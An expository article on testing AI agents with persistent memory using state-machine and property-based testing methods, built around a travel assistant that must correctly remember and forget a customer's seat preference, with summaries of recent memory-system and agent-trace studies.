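# Testing AI agents with persistent memory using state-machine methods from software verification

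## Agents with memory and the basics of stateful testing

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act over many steps. Many agents now also have persistent memory, meaning that they store information outside the model and use it in later sessions. Stateful testing is a family of software engineering methods for checking programs whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier. A tester, or more often a testing tool, runs sequences of operations on the program and compares what it does with what a correct program would do. An agent with persistent memory is such a program, so these methods should apply to it. But engineers developed them for software without two properties of these agents: most of what the agents store is free text, and they can answer the same message differently on a second try.

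*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that the usual agent resets after each task, so checking one episode at a time is enough. That stops being true once an agent carries preferences, permissions or half-finished commitments from one session into the next. The survey also found that research on such agents focuses more on storing and retrieving state than on correcting or removing it.

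### Why single steps are not enough

*Stateful tests*, a page in the manual for the Python library Hypothesis, uses the example of a program that stores one number. The number starts at zero and the only operation adds two, so the number should always be even. The program has a deliberate bug that adds one more whenever the result exceeds 50. A tester who calls the operation once gets 2, which is correct. Twenty-five calls in a row all give even numbers, but the twenty-sixth gives 53.

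The twenty-sixth call runs the same code on the same input as the first. Only the state differs, meaning everything about the past that can affect what the program does next. Peleska (2008) uses the term "time-bomb problem" for systems that behave properly for an unknown number of steps and then fail when some hidden condition arises, such as a counter overflowing. Testing only from the outside can never rule out such a failure, so the tester has to know or assume something about the system's internals, such as the maximum number of states.

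A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the moves between them. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, requires a finite state machine to have a finite number of states, and its next action and next state to depend only on the current state and the input. An operation is anything the tester can make the system do, such as adding two. A transition is one step from a state to the next, caused by an operation. Some operations make sense only in some states, so a tester can give an operation a precondition, which is a yes-or-no check on the current state. Another toy program in the Hypothesis manual can divide one by the stored number, and a precondition keeps the tool from choosing that operation while the number is zero.

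An invariant is a condition that must hold after every step, such as evenness here. An oracle is any procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. The evenness check is a weak oracle because it would also accept a program that added four each time.

A stronger oracle is a reference model, a small, simple program that holds the data and gives the answers that a correct system should. The example in the Hypothesis manual tests a database that keeps sets of values under keys on disk, using a Python dictionary as the reference model. The tool generates random sequences of saves and deletions, applies each one to both, and compares their contents. If someone removes the line that deletes values from the dictionary, the tool soon reports a short failing sequence that saves a value, deletes it and looks it up. The fault in this case is in the model, so a person still has to find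 out which program is wrong when the two disagree.

A test suite that exercises every transition once does not remove the need for long sequences. Chow showed that it finds every case where the system gives a wrong output, but can miss what he named a transfer error, where the system gives the right output and then enters the wrong state. Such an error shows up only in a later operation. Agents with memory are very exposed to this kind of error, because they can give the right output, "I'll remember that", whatever they have actually stored.

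Chow, who worked at Bell Laboratories, tried his method, part of the finite-state testing of the 1970s, by hand on three designs, including one for telephone switching. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state of a model to check whether a required property holds. *QuickCheck*, published by Claessen and Hughes in 2000, describes a method that takes less work. The programmer writes properties that Haskell functions should satisfy, and the tool tests them on many random inputs. In 2002, Claessen and Hughes published a follow-up paper on monadic programs, Haskell's form for code with side effects. Hypothesis applies the same idea to Python, and its stateful mode generates sequences of operations as well as their input values.

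### How an agent with memory works

Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon on Friday. The message goes to the harness, the ordinary program around the language model. The harness searches the memory store for relevant items and copies the best few into the model's input, along with the message and the recent conversation. The model then either answers or produces a tool call, such as a seat reservation. If it produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model answers. During this loop or just after it, the memory system processes the exchange and updates the store by adding, merging or deleting items. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by a team from BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes much the same loop, with the model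 reading from memory and adding to it for future use.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(u_t, W_t, R(M_t, u_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = \text{WRITE}(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $W_t$ the recent turns of the current session, and $M_t$ the persistent memory. $R$ retrieves the stored items relevant to the message, $\pi$ is the language model, and $a_t$ is its response. WRITE produces the memory for the next turn. Apart from the randomness, this is very nearly Chow's machine: one function gives the output and another gives the next state. The difficulty is that language models sit inside $\pi$ and often inside WRITE, so the same state and message need not lead to the same result. (Nor is $M_t$ the whole of the state; $W_t$ already belongs to it, and so may the contents of a booking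 database.)

Retrieval usually works by similarity. An encoder, itself a trained model, turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of some hundreds of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions. To compare a query $q$ with a stored item $i$, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings,

$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q||e_i|},$$

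which is 1 when the two point the same way, and returns the $k$ items with the highest scores. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, mostly use $k = 10$.

That formula has no term for whether an item is still true. "Prefers aisle seats" and "prefers window seats" are both about seats, so a question about seats will closely match both. In the experiments of *TEPA* (2026), once the user's preferences had fully reversed, an agent whose memory only ever added records succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The search kept finding the old preference because it was still on topic.

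Real memory systems differ in what they store and in what they do when a fact changes. In the original version of Mem0, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracted short facts from the conversation. The system looked up the ten stored facts most similar to each new one, and the model chose whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one or do nothing. The company dropped this scheme in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased useful information and that the new version only adds facts, so if a customer moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay in the store. According to Mem0's documentation, search is then supposed to rank the current fact higher, and developers who want to remove old facts can set expiry dates or call a separate delete function.

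Zep's *Graphiti* is an open-source system that stores a graph whose nodes are entities, such as people and products, and whose edges are facts that connect them. Each fact has a validity window that records when it became true and when new information replaced it. When that happens, Graphiti closes the window but keeps the old fact. It also keeps the raw data behind every fact.

A-MEM stores notes that each hold the original text, a timestamp, an embedding and links to related notes, along with keywords, tags and a short description that a language model writes. When A-MEM adds a note, the model may rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of the older notes nearest to it, so a single write may alter several notes that the user never mentioned.

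After a customer gives their seat preference as "aisle" and later as "window", a correct memory store might contain one fact, two facts, two facts with one marked as no longer valid, or two notes with revised descriptions. A tester who wants one test for all of these systems therefore has to start from how the assistant should behave rather than from what the store contains.

### The seat preference

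The travel assistant remembers only each customer's seat preference. It supports three operations. The customer can state a preference ("aisle" or "window"), ask the assistant to forget it, or make a request that depends on it, either a direct question or a flight booking.

There are also three correct states: never told, held and forgotten. The preference starts as never told. Telling a value puts it in the held state, and telling a new value replaces the old one. Forgetting has the precondition that a value is held, and it leads to the forgotten state, from which the customer may tell a value again. Asking changes nothing. If a value is held, the assistant should use the one the customer told it most recently; otherwise it should have no value to use and should ask which seat the customer wants. "Never told" and "forgotten" call for the same behaviour, but they are separate states because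 only after a forget request is there an old value that could come back.

Now suppose the memory system only adds records, except that it handles a forget request by searching for the current seat preference and deleting the record it finds.

| Operation | Correct state | Records in the store | Visible behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell "aisle" | Held: aisle | aisle | Confirms |
| Tell "window" | Held: window | aisle, window | Confirms |
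| Forget | Forgotten | aisle | Confirms |
| Ask (book a flight) | Forgotten | aisle | Books an aisle seat |

The customer asked the assistant to forget, but it went back to a preference that was already out of date before the request. Exposing this bug takes two stated preferences, a forget request and a booking, so shorter histories miss it. If the customer says "aisle", asks the assistant to forget, and then books, the deletion removes the only record and the assistant behaves correctly. If the customer says "aisle", then "window", and then books, the newer record ranks higher and the assistant correctly picks a window seat.

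Which step contains the bug depends on the design. In the 2025 version of Mem0, the model should have updated or deleted the aisle record when the user said "window", so the bug would be a transfer error at that step, even though the agent's confirmation was correct. An add-only store is meant to keep both records, so the bug is in the deletion step, which removes only one of them.

Real systems often fail in this way. Xie and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 long synthetic dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something, and tested six memory systems on it with up to three language models. Each dialogue has a twin without the requests, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit for forgetting it. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, though the standard is strict. A request passes only if the system withstands five kinds of attempt to extract the fact and also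 keeps every unrelated fact the benchmark checks. On plain follow-up questions, the best memory system still behaved correctly only 40.6% of the time. Systems did better when asked to replace one value with another. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but the old value usually survived and reappeared under attack. The seat failure requires only these two faults, an old value that remains after it is replaced and a forget request that does not reach it.

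Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, trace a similar history through a memory that handles it correctly. A user says that a payments service runs on the database PostgreSQL 14, a migration log later shows version 16, and the user then asks the agent to forget the database. A language model proposes facts, but fixed rules decide which value is current and what a deletion erases. The rules erase both versions and keep only a marker that a deletion took place, so a question about the database the next day returns no value. This works as long as the model recognises that each statement and request concerns the same property, and models can get this wrong. Still, when requests only described the fact to forget, no deleted value came back in any of their tests, which used a synthetic workload they built.

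### Three layers to test

A tester can look for the seat bug in the harness, in the memory system or in the whole agent.

The harness can be tested as conventional software if the tester replaces the language model with a mock, which returns answers fixed in advance. Kohl and colleagues do this and record a trace of every step, so that automated checks can compare what the agent's components did with what they should have done. For the travel assistant, the mock might produce a call to delete a record, and the test would check that the harness passes on the right record for the right customer. Such a test is quick and repeatable, but it cannot show whether a real model would make that call.

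At the memory-system layer, the tester leaves out the travel assistant and calls the store directly, with two adds, a delete and a search, then inspects what the search returns. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) treats this layer as a data-management problem, with four operators (ingestion, revision, forgetting and retrieval) and six correctness conditions. The seat operations fit the four operators well enough, since the first tell is an ingestion and later ones are revisions. But Mem0 and A-MEM call a language model whenever they write to memory, so this layer is only partly conventional software.

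Testing the whole agent means holding the conversation and checking the booking. This is necessary even when the memory system passes all its own tests. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a testing tool, U-Fuzz, that found failures across several memory systems in which the stored memory was correct but the agent used it wrongly. Results also vary most from run to run when the whole agent is tested. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* presents a benchmark whose tasks include travel bookings. For tasks that change the database, a fixed program compares the final contents with the correct ones. With GPT-5.1, by now an old model, and no memory system, only about 30% of the travel tasks succeeded on all five attempts. When results are this inconsistent, one booking with the right seat is weak evidence that the assistant has forgotten anything.

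## What an agent's state is and when two states count as the same

To find out whether the travel assistant has really forgotten a seat preference, a tester has to look at more than the memory store. What happened earlier in a history can affect later behaviour through at least five places:

- The model's current input holds the recent conversation and tool results, and often a summary that the harness made when older turns no longer fitted.
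- The memory store holds notes or facts from earlier sessions.
- The search index holds the embeddings through which retrieval finds those notes. It is often a separate copy, so a deletion can remove a note and miss its index entry.
- Files and databases hold whatever the agent's tools have changed. An assistant with an empty memory store may still look up last month's booking and find an aisle seat there.
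- Timers and background jobs hold work that has yet to happen. If a nightly job turns each day's conversations into notes, a customer can ask the assistant to forget "aisle" at noon, and the job can write it back at midnight.

Formal accounts of agents don't always count all of these as memory. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) counts both the model's input and external stores as the agent's memory, but gives the environment its own state. For a tester, the booking database counts as state whether it is classed as memory or environment, because its contents depend on the history and can change the next answer. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats retrieval as an optional part of each step, so a difference in the store can go unnoticed for a long time.

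The model's weights and the harness code also affect every answer, but they normally don't record the agent's history. A tester can treat the two together as one version of the agent and restart testing when either changes.

### Telling two states apart

Most of what these places hold doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Two copies of the assistant might have different timestamps on the same note and still always book the same seats. A tester needs only enough of the past to predict how the agent will act, whatever happens next.

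Automata theory has an exact version of this idea, which *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, an essay from a research fellowship, applies to deterministic agents. Take two histories, $h$ and $h'$. Let $\text{out}(h, w)$ be the outputs the agent gives during a further sequence of operations $w$ if it has already been through $h$. The two histories are equivalent if

$$\text{out}(h, w) = \text{out}(h', w) \quad \text{for every continuation } w.$$

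This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s for machines that accept or reject strings. Equivalent histories form a class, and the smallest machine that produces the same behavior has one state per class. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine can produce it. An agent that outputs 1 on every tenth step has ten classes. An agent that outputs 1 whenever the number of ones in its input so far is a perfect square has infinitely many, because it has to keep an exact count.

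The correct travel assistant has three classes: no value, aisle and window. One question about seats is enough to distinguish any two of them. "Never told" and "forgotten" belong to the same class because they call for the same behaviour, but a real assistant may treat them differently. In the failing history from the previous section, the assistant booked an aisle seat after the forget request, but it would have asked a question if the customer had never stated a preference. The bug is that a single booking distinguishes two histories that no continuation should distinguish.

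The faulty store also has more states than the correct one. Each forget request deletes only the newest record. If the customer repeats the request, as an annoyed customer might, each repeat deletes one more. A tester can therefore read out the whole list of old preferences by alternating bookings with forget requests. Any two lists that differ belong to different classes, and a list can have any length, so one wrong deletion rule has turned a three-state assistant into one with infinitely many states. (The precondition in the original example, which allows a forget request only when a value should be held, would hide everything except the two newest records.)

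One continuation that produces different outputs is enough to show that two states differ, but showing that they are the same means ruling out every such continuation. If a machine has $n$ states, checking continuations of at most $n - 1$ operations is enough. This is one reason Peleska wanted testers to know or assume a maximum number of states, but nobody has a useful maximum for a store of free text. A language model can also answer the same question differently on a second try, so two states count as the same only if every continuation produces each output with the same probability in both. Testers can only estimate these probabilities from repeated runs.

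### Why comparing text does not settle it

Two saved states are equivalent if they match byte for byte, but two histories hardly ever produce identical text, so comparing bytes puts nearly every history in a state of its own. "Prefers aisle seats" and "wants to sit on the aisle" ought to lead to the same bookings. The bookings could still differ, because the encoder gives the two notes different embeddings, and in a crowded store one may reach the top ten search results while the other doesn't.

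Asking both agents the same question and comparing the answers has the opposite problem, because it can count different states as the same. Suppose one customer said "aisle" and later "window", and another said only "window". Both get window seats today, and with the three operations of the example, a correct assistant should treat them alike from then on. If we add a fourth operation, "go back to what I had before", the first customer should get an aisle seat, while the second has nothing to go back to. The new operation splits one class of equivalent states into two, and a memory system that overwrote "aisle" cannot carry out the first customer's request.

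Zhang (2026), in *Correct Now, Insufficient Later*, built an experiment around pairs like this. Write $A(h, q)$ for the correct answer to question $q$ after history $h$, and $h \oplus u$ for the history $h$ followed by an update $u$. Each pair of histories satisfies

$$A(h_0, q) = A(h_1, q) \quad \text{but} \quad A(h_0 \oplus u, q) \neq A(h_1 \oplus u, q).$$

In the simplest case, the current value is X in both histories, but the previous value was A in one and B in the other. An update then revokes X, so the correct answers become A and B. If the memory has stored the same text for both histories, whatever reads it gets the same input in both cases and can't reliably answer both correctly. Random guessing is right at most half the time on average across the two histories.

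The histories were logs of symbolic events, such as setting, copying or revoking a value, with 32 irrelevant records mixed in. There were 24 pairs, four for each of six ways an earlier event can become relevant again, such as a rollback, an expiry date, or the return of a revoked record. For each history, a memory method had to fit what it kept into 1,200 bytes without knowing the update. A language model then answered the question from that memory, once before and once after the update. Zhang compared twelve memory conditions on two models, DeepSeek and GLM, with two repeats, giving 96 answers per cell below.

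| What the memory kept | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after | GLM, before | GLM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid versions and deletion markers | 96 | 96 | 78 | 82 |
| Newest version only | 96 | 32 | 84 | 23 |
| All valid versions, no deletion markers | 95 | 79 | 82 | 65 |
| Events that a language model wrote down | 76 | 62 | 64 | 56 |
| The full history, with no size limit | 96 | 95 | 83 | 75 |

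With DeepSeek, the memory that kept only the newest version answered every question correctly before the update and a third of them after it. With GLM, the newest-only memory scored higher before the update than the memory that kept all versions, so a tester who checked only current answers would have picked the worse memory. In 12 of the 24 pairs, the newest-only memory had stored identical text for both histories, so it could answer correctly for at most one of them.

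Deletion markers matter most for forgetting. When a revoked record arrived a second time, both models got all 16 answers wrong using a memory without markers, because it contained no sign that the record was no longer valid. With markers, one model got all 16 right and the other got 15. The travel assistant's nightly job could cause the same failure by writing an old preference back. A store that has deleted "aisle" without keeping a marker looks the same as one that never held it, but the two should react differently when the job runs.

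Zhang also ran a separate program that worked out the answer directly from each memory, to see whether a wrong answer came from the memory or from the model reading it. With the best memory, all 14 of GLM's failures after the update were formatting errors, with the right values in the wrong wrapper. The program could not parse 16 of the memories that GLM wrote itself, yet GLM still answered correctly from seven of them. Text that breaks the expected format may still contain everything the model needs, so a strict comparison program would count too many states as different.

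Another check replaced all the names in the logs with random ones of the same length. This should not affect the results, since the structure of each history and the correct answers stay the same. The best method had originally kept the needed record in all 8 histories where a later event referred to a record that had looked irrelevant. After renaming, it did so in only 94 of 320, because it had been breaking ties alphabetically. When Zhang removed the dependence on names, the corrected method kept the record in only 2 of the original 8 histories, so the perfect score had depended on how the names happened to sort.

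No tie-breaking rule could fix this in general. If a history contains $N$ independent values, each with $d$ possibilities, and a later question may ask for any of them, then the memory needs at least

$$b \geq N \log_2 d$$

bits. With fewer, two different histories would share a memory, and some question would expose the difference. So a tester can only ask whether two states are equivalent for a stated set of questions and updates. The study is small, and its methods work on event logs whose grammar they already know, so the percentages say little about real conversations. The arguments about shared memories don't depend on the sample at all.

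### Machines learned from agent runs

If nearly every concrete state is unique, a tester has to group similar states together. An abstraction function does this by mapping each concrete state to one of a limited number of labels, called abstract states. A search can then detect when it has returned to an abstract state, and the tester can count how many abstract states the tests have reached. To define the function, the tester has to decide which differences between concrete states the labels can ignore.

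The simplest label is the last thing the agent did. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses this label to build state machines from twelve public datasets of recorded runs, including those of coding, web and customer-service agents. Each message is first turned into an activity, usually the name of the tool being called. A run of the travel assistant might become this sequence: user message, memory search, reply, user message, memory search, booking, reply.

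The method then combines all the runs into a prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a run. The example has seven steps, so its tree is a chain of eight states, including the start. Next, the method merges states that have the same last activity. The states after the two memory searches become one, from which the agent can either reply or make a booking. The states after the two user messages also merge, as do those after the two replies. This leaves five states, one for the start and one for each of the four activities. The number of states always equals the number of activities plus one, because every state except the start is now defined only by its last activity.

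Finally, the method drops any transition that occurred only once across all runs, unless it is the only way out of its state. This makes the machine simpler, but a tester may be looking for those rare transitions.

The smallest resulting machine had 7 states, for a set of phone tasks with 6 activities, and the largest had 43 states, for a telecom support agent with 42 activities. Cho and colleagues use replay fitness to measure how well a machine describes new runs. If a run has $T$ activities and the machine can follow $k$ of them, its fitness is $k/T$, and a dataset's score is the average over its runs. Every dataset scored at least 0.997 on runs that the method had not used to build the machine.

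The high fitness is less impressive than it sounds, because merging keeps every transition and adds new combinations. Beginnings that end in the same activity share a state, so each can continue in every way the others did. A new run therefore replays perfectly as long as each pair of neighbouring activities occurred somewhere in the training runs. With at most 42 activities, the common pairs turn up quickly. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, fitness reached 0.99 after 240 of the 1,600 training runs. An older learning algorithm in the same comparison merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence, and it also scored 1.000. Fitness alone predicted whether a run would fail no better than chance.

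The machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. They were weaker on real runs with a single step removed, rejecting between 61% and 80% of these for the three customer-service agents. A tester would expect to see a missing step if an assistant confirmed a request to forget something but never called the delete function.

The same caution applies to a finding about different language models. Cho and colleagues built a single machine from the runs of four models, and it replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes behaviour more than the model does, but the machine already contained the transitions of all four models. Their other test, in which machines built from one model's runs replayed the runs of the others, is more convincing. Average fitness in that test was between 0.962 and 0.990, depending on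 the task.

An earlier conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* called the machine "provably minimal". The full paper drops this claim and explains that the machine is not the smallest one for the observed runs. The method merges histories that end alike, whether or not they have the same possible continuations, which is the Myhill–Nerode criterion for treating two histories as the same state. The machine is still useful for organizing statistics by state. Cho and colleagues used figures such as each state's error rate and message length to predict failures, with a score of up to 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

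For an agent with memory, though, the machine's states leave out what the memory contains. Suppose two customers each ask for a flight, and the memory store holds "aisle" for one and "window" for the other. Both runs consist of a user message, a memory search, a booking and a reply, so the machine passes through the same states in both, with perfect fitness. It would do so even if the assistant booked the wrong seat every time.

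Defining activities in more detail helps only a little. If "book aisle" and "book window" count as separate activities, the two runs are in different states at the booking, but both are in the "memory search" state before it and the "reply" state after it. In the "memory search" state, the machine can only give the overall share of customers who get each seat.

### Labels that keep the preference

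To separate the two customers, the label has to include something about what the store holds. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) lets a domain expert choose what to include. The expert writes a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, and the abstract state is the list of answers. With $n$ predicates there are at most $2^n$ states, and fewer once the expert excludes impossible combinations. In one example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on, so the predicates concern the stove and the robot's location. The system counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on every transition. For instance, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 cases, and the stove was on in the next state in 31 of them, which gives a probability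 of 16.85%. While the robot works, the system uses the chain to estimate how likely the robot is to stay safe, and steps in if the probability falls too low.

For the travel assistant, useful predicates might be "the store holds a seat preference", "the newest stored value is aisle" and "the customer has asked to forget since last stating a preference". The second predicate distinguishes the two customers. A program has to evaluate each predicate, which is easy when the preference is in a database field. When it is in free-text notes, the program needs another language model, which can be wrong.

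Cho and colleagues' machines predicted failures better than this method on all five datasets they tested, with an average score of 0.817 against 0.641. Nobody had written predicates for those datasets, so they used the activity itself as the state, which left out the part of the method that could tell the two customers apart. Adding predicates can require more runs, because each new one can double the number of states and every state needs enough visits for reliable probabilities. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario in their driving tests and acknowledge that this is far below what their formal guarantee requires.

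A language model can also choose the labels. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent trying to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each. A language model proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses it received, merges categories with similar meanings, and then labels every step with an action category and a response category. The Alergia algorithm builds a prefix tree from these pairs and merges states when what follows them is statistically similar enough. This is much closer to Myhill–Nerode than merging by last activity because it compares futures, so two states with the same label can stay separate if the agent tends to act differently afterwards.

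The learned models contained information about the task. A small language model gained full control of the target in 3 of 60 attempts without help, and in 17 of 60 with the best of four methods for giving it information from the larger model's runs. With the other three methods, it succeeded between 1 and 5 times.

Whether this approach separates the two customers depends on the categories. "Found an aisle preference" and "found a window preference" mean much the same, so the model could easily merge them into "found a preference". If the bookings keep their own labels, Alergia might still tell the customers apart by the bookings that follow, but only with enough runs. In tests by Cho and colleagues, Alergia tended to find more states as the data grew, because small differences became statistically clear. With 20 runs, it would probably merge two states that differ only in a rare failure.

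*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) turns each step into a list of numbers, using either simple features such as the tool type and error code or a text encoder, and then clusters similar steps into the same state. The simple features don't distinguish the two customers. A text encoder might, but "prefers aisle seats" and "prefers window seats" have similar embeddings, which is the same problem that arose with retrieval.

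What this method adds is a check on its own labels. A Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The method fits a second model in which the next state depends on the last two, and compares them with a standard formula, the Akaike information criterion:

$$\Delta = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ measure how well each model fits the data, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of parameters. If $\Delta$ is negative, the second model fits better by enough to justify its extra parameters, so the current label leaves out something about the past. On 15 sets of simulated runs in which the last two states mattered, this check rejected the simple chain every time. A test that only compared how long successful runs took never rejected it, so a chain can predict those times well and still have the wrong states.

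The validation used simulated runs, and tests on recorded runs from real agents are still to come. A more basic limit for agents with memory is that the check goes back only one extra step, while a customer may have stated the seat preference several sessions and hundreds of steps ago. A more direct check for the travel assistant would take runs with the same current label, split them by what the customer said earlier, and compare the bookings.

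### What a finite machine requires

All of these methods assume that a finite-state machine can describe the agent. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) work out when that is true. They distinguish three cases, based on what the program around the language model lets the model keep from one step to the next.

If persistent memory has a fixed limit and all of it is part of the state, the possible runs form a regular language, which a finite machine can describe. Adding probabilities makes the agent a finite Markov chain, or a Markov decision process if some choices have no known probability. Existing tools can then calculate, for example, how likely the agent is to book a flight without the customer's confirmation. If memory can grow but works strictly as a stack, where only the newest item is accessible, the possible runs form a context-free language,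 and algorithms can still answer many such questions. The faulty seat store works this way because each new preference goes on top and each forget request takes one off. But if the agent can write without limit and read back any item, it can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever reach a bad state. Most of the memory systems in the previous section are in this last group unless someone limits their memory.

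The finite case also needs an abstraction that is "exact for control", meaning that whenever two concrete states have the same label, the program must allow the same actions in both, and those actions must lead to the same next labels. This condition alone is too weak for the seat example. A harness that lets the model book any seat allows the same bookings whichever preference the store holds, so a label that ignores the preference would pass. The definition rules out such a label by also requiring the state to include everything persistent that can influence later decisions.

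A storage limit is easy to set and in theory makes any agent finite, but it still leaves too many states to be practical. The 1,200 bytes in Zhang's experiment allow up to $2^{9600}$ different memories, a number with almost 2,900 digits. Limiting the kinds of things the agent can store works better. Koohestani and colleagues describe a booking agent that keeps the destination, date and budget in slots with a fixed set of possible values. A seat slot with the values "none", "aisle" and "window" would give the travel assistant exactly the three states it should have, and comparing two of them would take one line of code.

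This works only if the slot is the model's only source for the preference. Koohestani and colleagues list the model's input as a weak point because it serves as a second memory that the slots don't cover. If yesterday's conversation is still in the input when the customer asks for a flight, or the assistant can look up an old booking, the slot may contain "none" while the model gets "aisle" from the conversation or the booking.

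## Deciding whether a remembered answer is right

An empty seat slot does not by itself show that the assistant has forgotten, so a tester also has to make a booking and know which seat would be correct. A person can work out the correct seat from a history of four messages, but for fifty messages from several customers, a program has to do it. The standard method is stateful property-based testing.

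This method applies QuickCheck's random testing to whole sequences of operations. It first appeared in a commercial version of QuickCheck for the language Erlang, according to the documentation of the Haskell library quickcheck-state-machine. John Hughes, who co-invented QuickCheck, co-founded a company in 2006 to develop that version and describes the work in *Experiences with QuickCheck*.

### Generating histories against a reference model

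Hughes, in *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane*, a set of slides, explains the method with a circular buffer, which is a queue of fixed size. The reference model is a plain list. For each operation, the tester writes three short functions:

- The precondition checks the model's current state. For "get", the buffer must exist and contain something.
- The transition function computes the model's next state. For "get", it removes the first item from the list.
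- The postcondition compares the real result with the model. "Get" must return the item that was first in the list.

If the tool generates put 1, put 2, get, put 3, get, the model goes through [1], [1, 2], [2], [2, 3] and [3], so the two gets must return 1 and 2. The tool repeats this with many random sequences and checks any invariants after each step. Since the precondition depends only on the model, the tool can determine which operations are allowed without relying on the system it is testing.

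For the travel assistant, the reference model can be a dictionary with one entry per customer:

```
each history starts with:
    assistant = new_assistant()     # empty memory, no bookings
    model = {}                      # customer -> seat; no entry = no value

tell(c, seat):
    assistant.send(c, "I prefer " + seat + " seats.")
    model[c] = seat

forget(c):                          # precondition: c in model
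    assistant.send(c, "Please forget my seat preference.")
    delete model[c]

book(c, date):                      # precondition: date is unused
    assistant.send(c, "Book me a flight to Lisbon on " + date)
    if c in model:  assert booking(c, date).seat == model[c]
    else:           assert booking(c, date) is None

after every step:
    assert no customer has a booking they did not ask for
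```

Each message opens a new session so that the assistant can't get the preference from the recent conversation instead of from memory. When the test's model has no entry for a customer, a correct assistant asks which seat they want. The test ends the session there, because answering would count as telling the assistant a new preference. Both checks in "book" read the booking database, so nobody has to interpret the assistant's reply.

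The test should use only two or three customers, because with a thousand, hardly any forget requests would come from someone who had stated two preferences. Hypothesis provides bundles for this. A bundle is a pool of generated values that several operations draw from, so a deletion is likely to target a key that an earlier step saved.

How likely is a random history to find the seat bug from the first section? With one customer, and an even choice among the allowed operations, a four-step history has to consist of telling a seat, telling a seat again, forgetting and booking. The second seat may be the same as the first, since the faulty store keeps a record of each statement and deletes only one. The probability is

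$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{36},$$

because the tool chooses among three operations while the model holds a value and between two while it doesn't. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 histories of up to 50 steps, and most histories of that length would run into the bug. It then reduces the failing history automatically and prints it as a short program. On a small database, 5,000 steps cost next to nothing. On an agent, every one of them needs at least one call to a language model.

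The tester also has to settle questions about the specification when writing the dictionary. For example, this test fails if the assistant copies the aisle seat from last month's booking after a forget request, but some product managers would say it should pass.

The reference model can be much simpler than the system. Dets, a storage component of Erlang, has over 6,000 lines of code, and Hughes tested it with a specification of under 100 lines whose model is more or less a list of records. Engineers at the payments company Klarna had been seeing two kinds of error from Dets every other month for a year. They had worked on the problem for more than six weeks and had suspected, among other things, very large files. The generated tests reproduced the errors with five or six calls on a database with at most one record, and each fix then took less than a day.

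Some disagreements that such tests find come from faults in the specification. For Volvo, Hughes's team turned 3,000 pages of a car-software standard into 20,000 lines of QuickCheck and found 200 problems, 100 of them in the standard itself. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent write Hypothesis tests for 100 Python packages. They checked a sample of 50 of its bug reports and found that 56% described real bugs. In another report, the agent wrote that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that they had intended this, because the function supports different calendars.

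### Planting the facts

The seat test generates the messages itself, so the right answer is already known. Many memory benchmarks instead start with a finished conversation from which someone extracts questions and answers, and this produces errors in the answer keys. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit that found 99 errors in 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) in LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of long conversations. Three annotators working on *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 in 314, about the same rate.

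Spencer reverses the order and generates the facts before the text. A program first samples the life of a fictional person as a list of dated facts. A language model then writes chats and emails that contain them, another step checks that each fact appears in the text, and question templates take their answers from the list. Longer lives are easy to generate, so Spencer could run the same test after three and nine simulated weeks. A memory of limited size led at three weeks with 94.2%. By nine weeks it had discarded early material, and its score on questions about that material had dropped from 96.3% to 72.2%. A graph memory had risen to 90.4% overall, so the shorter test would have favoured the wrong system.

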